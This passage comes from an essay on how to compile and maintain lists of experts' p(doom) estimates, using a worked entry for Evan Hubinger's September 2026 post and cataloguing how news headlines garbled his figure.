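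A list that accepts everything in print keeps those eight people but also includes Elon Musk's second-hand 20–30%. Forum comments are even less reliable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once put the risk of doom at "less than 50%", and one commenter inferred from an interview with him that he had since become less worried. Another had listened to a different interview and replied, paraphrasing Bostrom, that his estimate had gone up. A list's keeper can use an exchange like this to find the interviews, but neither comment belongs on the list.

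A reasonable compromise is to put reported figures in a separate table that names whoever reported each one. This takes little extra work, and readers can see that Musk's 20–30% is somebody else's account of his opinion. But people who copy a number tend to omit its label, so the two tables need to look different enough that nobody merges them by accident.

A list also needs a place for people who give no number. When Evan Hubinger's post set off a public argument in September 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction" but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid the various ways AI could go badly, according to Zeteo. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*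 (2026). A table of percentages would omit both, even though they work at companies that build the technology.

Including people who haven't given a number takes little work per person, but it removes the natural limit on a list's size, because far more people have talked about the risk than have put a number on it. ControlAI's page is very long as a result. The keeper also has to choose which sentence to quote, and a bad choice can make someone sound calmer or more frightened than they are. One workable limit is to include people without a number only if they hold the kind of job that would have qualified them for the list had they given one.

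### Asking the person

The quickest way to fill an empty horizon or event field is to ask the person who gave the estimate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an off-the-cuff estimate in an interview that other people cited as an example of optimism among researchers. When a reader later offered him several wordings for what he had meant, Shah picked one that covered only human extinction by AI systems working against people and assumed no extra effort from those already concerned about the long-term future. His estimate on that assumption was 1 in 10, and he said that if such efforts halved the risk, his estimate without the assumption would be 1 in 20. Only Shah could have supplied that correction, and in that case a list that had recorded his answer as 10% without the assumption would have shown a figure twice as high as it should be.

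Writing to 39 people takes an afternoon, and chasing the ones who don't answer takes much longer. Some will decline, as Legg did when a LessWrong user asked him for a follow-up. An entry shouldn't depend on a reply, because a person could then remove an embarrassing figure by staying silent.

A reply is also a new statement. Someone who said "maybe 20%" on a podcast in 2023 and reads it in an email three years later may tidy it up, or may give their current opinion and believe they already held it in 2023. The keeper should enter the reply, with its own date, next to the original words. If possible, the person should reply in public, because with a private email readers have to trust the keeper, as they do with AI Impacts' row for Peter Wildeford.

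### Corrections and review dates

Each line in a log of corrections needs only five things: the date, the entry, the old text, the new text and the reason. The reason matters most. Readers would have learned from one line ("entered an input to his estimate as the estimate") why Yoshua Bengio's figure in Wikipedia's table went from 20% to 50% and back.

Wikipedia's page history and PauseAI's repository already store every change, so their keepers would only have to add the reasons. Keeping the log takes a minute per edit and can be embarrassing. It also gives people who have already copied a mistake, as Shendruk did with Musk's 10–30%, one place to look for corrections.

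A review date commits the keeper to looking for newer statements even when nothing prompts a search. If each entry takes fifteen minutes, reviewing 39 entries takes nearly ten hours, or 39 hours a year if done every three months. That is a lot for a volunteer, and much of the time would be spent on people who hardly ever speak about AI.

Yearly reviews take less work but can miss large changes. The blogger Liam Robins, whose p(doom) rose during his debate with Liron Shapira, published a figure of 3.38% and, just over a year later, 17.42%. A keeper with limited time could check the most quoted people every three months and the rest once a year, with an extra check whenever someone changes jobs, publishes a book or testifies before a legislature.

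### One entry in full

Hubinger's post of September 2026 is a good test of the format because it is short, public and unusually clear, and journalists changed it in many ways. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and job that day | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic |
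| Figure | >10% |
| Exact words | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and, in the next sentence, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." (The keeper's copy should have all three sentences of the post.) |
| Question asked | None. Reply to Coxon's post about what people building AI believe |
| Event | AI kills all humans. How it would happen: not stated |
| Horizon | "within the next decade", so until September 2036 |
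| Conditions | Not stated |
| Statement date | 9 September 2026, 01:27 UTC (the evening of 8 September in California) |
| Link with timestamp | Post on X, number 2097497037956891126. No timestamp needed |
| Archived copy | Keeper to save one. Zeteo reproduces the post in full |
| Last check | 5 December 2026, in Wikipedia's table, which had the same figure. Search of his later posts still to do |
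| Earlier entries | None known |

Careful reporters disagreed about the date of Hubinger's post, even though the date looks like the easiest field to fill in. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, dated the post to Tuesday, 8 September. CBS News put it on Wednesday, in a passage quoted on the forum Drudge Retort by lamplighter (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'*. The same forum page has a repost of Hubinger's words stamped 11:06 PM on 8 September, but the copy of the original on Zeteo's page is stamped 1:27 AM on 9 September, so the repost seems more than two hours older than the post.

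The time of the post can be calculated from the number in its address. Dividing that number by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives 500,082,263,459, the milliseconds since the starting point of X's clock in November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks. That converts to 01:27:18 on 9 September in UTC, the international standard time. It was then 6:27 on Tuesday evening in San Francisco, 9:27 in New York and 2:27 on Wednesday morning in London, where one of the CBS article's two named reporters is based. Both dates are therefore correct, depending on the time zone. Wikipedia's "8 September" is right for California, and the repost's stamp must be in an American time zone. If the list's keeper records the time zone with the date, the next person to check it won't need to do this calculation.

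For the event field, GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI systems might wipe people out. A list that relied on this post alone could not sort his entry by cause, such as misuse or loss of control.

Coders need the most restraint when filling in the conditions field. Hubinger also wrote that he was worried about AI building a smarter version of itself, according to the British radio station Gaydio. That worry belongs in a note because it explains where he thinks the danger will come from. It isn't a condition, because he didn't say "if such systems arrive". His figure already allows for the possibility that they won't arrive within ten years. Adding the condition would weaken his claim, since a 10% risk if superintelligence arrives is a smaller overall risk than an unconditional 10%.

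### How the figure changed in the press

On Wednesday, within a day of the post, Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty, Gaydio reported. But people who saw only the headlines could have come away with several different claims.

Most of the confusion came from the two deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" was three or four years away, depending on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030, and he gave no percentage. Hubinger gave a percentage and a ten-year period. Reporters who put both men in one headline combined the name, number and deadline in most of the possible ways.

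The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline into a claim nobody had made. The article itself correctly credits Hubinger with more than 10% over ten years, so readers could have caught the error by reading past the headline. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gives Coxon Hubinger's longer deadline. It also calls Coxon a safety researcher, though Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Leong's article attributes the figure correctly further down.

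Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, has a subtler version of the same problem, because the headline combines two men's claims in a single quotation. "Could kill us all" is Coxon's phrase, and the ten years are Hubinger's, so anyone searching for the quoted sentence won't find it in either man's post. The body of the article keeps the two claims separate.

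Axios quoted all three sentences of Hubinger's post, but its opening line still says that three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline. Shendruk's 2030 date was a similar mistake. Confusing Coxon's claim with Hubinger's may also explain why a Chinese report by 凤凰网 on Geoffrey Hinton's Newsnight interview says he was responding to Coxon's claim of a more than 10% chance within ten years, when both the number and the period are Hubinger's.

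Other reports changed the figure or its conditions. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, drops the "greater than" sign, which turns a lower limit into an estimate. Her first sentence adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". This suggests that Hubinger would give a lower number if companies took precautions, but his post doesn't give one. The addition is understandable, since he went on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), keeps "more than" but leaves out the ten years.

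Fortune (2026) compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which researchers gave 10% when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The survey's question also covered outcomes other than extinction, so the similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence that Hubinger's view is typical.

Two outlets got Hubinger's job wrong. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) called him a former employee, probably by confusing him with Coxon. Its headline also reads as if Hubinger had said "Shut It Down", but the only similar words in the article are in a viewer's joke about billionaires. Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) called him a cybersecurity specialist. Neither mistake changes his figure, but both affect how much weight a reader gives it, since a serving head of alignment has more to lose by speaking out than someone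 who has already left.

Plenty of the coverage was accurate. Tom's Hardware covered both men in one headline but kept their statements separate. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the number a personal estimate, "not a company forecast", a distinction that headlines beginning "Anthropic researcher" tend to obscure.

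Several of the worst errors are in the headlines of articles whose text has the facts right. Search results show little more than the headline, so someone compiling a list who copies figures from them will pick up more mistakes than someone who opens the articles.

### What machines can do

Software could do much of the routine work. The Longterm Wiki, an experimental reference site on AI safety, gives each page a review interval and ranks the pages that are overdue. It appears to rank them by dividing the number of days since the last edit by the review interval in days, then multiplying by the page's score out of 100, which presumably measures importance.

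In a list from February 2026, the page on the OpenAI Foundation had gone nine days without an edit on a weekly schedule and had a score of 85, so its priority was 9/7 × 0.85, or 1.09. The page on the Center for AI Safety had gone 51 days without an edit on a three-week schedule, but its score was only 42, so its priority was 51/21 × 0.42, or 1.02. The formula therefore put the OpenAI Foundation page first because it was more important, although it was only two days late and the other page was a month late.

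A p(doom) list could use the same method, with two changes. The score could measure how often people quote an entry, and the clock should start at the last check instead of the last edit. The method still needs someone to do the reviewing, though. According to the Longterm Wiki, nobody has actively maintained the wiki since May 2026. A review schedule on an unmaintained page can mislead readers into thinking that someone is following it.

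A script can also do dull jobs that people put off, such as testing every link once a week, saving copies, comparing a page with its saved copy, and searching new transcripts for a person's name near words like "chance" or "extinction". It can also look for the entry's figure in the cited source, which catches some errors that editors missed. In Wikipedia's December 2026 table, it would flag Altman's entry, because he never said ">0%", and Amodei's, because the Axios article supports 25% but not 10%. It would wrongly pass Holden Karnofsky's 10–90%, because both numbers are in his post, although he was using them to describe other people's overconfidence. It would have passed Bengio's 50% for the same reason.

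Finding a number is much easier than finding out whose it is. One developer built a search tool that covers 392 podcast episodes, most of them about AI safety, and announced it with a summary of what various people had said about p(doom). The summary gives Sundar Pichai's figure as about 10%, but that figure came from his interviewer, Lex Fridman. It also gives Daniel Kokotajlo's as around 20%, while Wikipedia's table lists 70–80%. The tool or the developer could have introduced these errors, but a reader who listened to the passages would have a good chance of catching them.

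Almost any search for percentages would mistake some other figures for p(doom) estimates. During the September argument, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for "a 1% higher chance" that people get through this alive, as Zeteo's page shows. A script that looks for numbers near words like "alive" would pick up the 1%, but that is the improvement he would accept in exchange for his shares, not his estimate of the chance of survival.

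AI systems that read whole passages should do better at this than a script. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. The summary in its *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) keeps Coxon's statements separate from Hubinger's, which several human headline writers failed to do. But it omits the percentage and the deadlines, which are the hardest parts to handle.

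A keeper who wants an AI system to check entries can first test it on cases with known answers. Several faulty entries from the public lists are good test cases: Altman's joke, Karnofsky's description of other people, Bengio's inputs, Leike's agreement with his interviewer, and Pichai's supposed 10%. The test should also include sound entries, to show how often the system flags them by mistake. The keeper should repeat the test after switching to a new model.

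False alarms matter because most entries are correct. Suppose 3 of 39 figures are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. On average it will flag about six entries (2.7 wrong and 3.6 correct), so more than half of its warnings will be mistaken. It would still be well worth using, since a person would have about six sources to open instead of 39. That person should also open the sources for a few unflagged entries, since any errors the checker missed will be among the unflagged ones.
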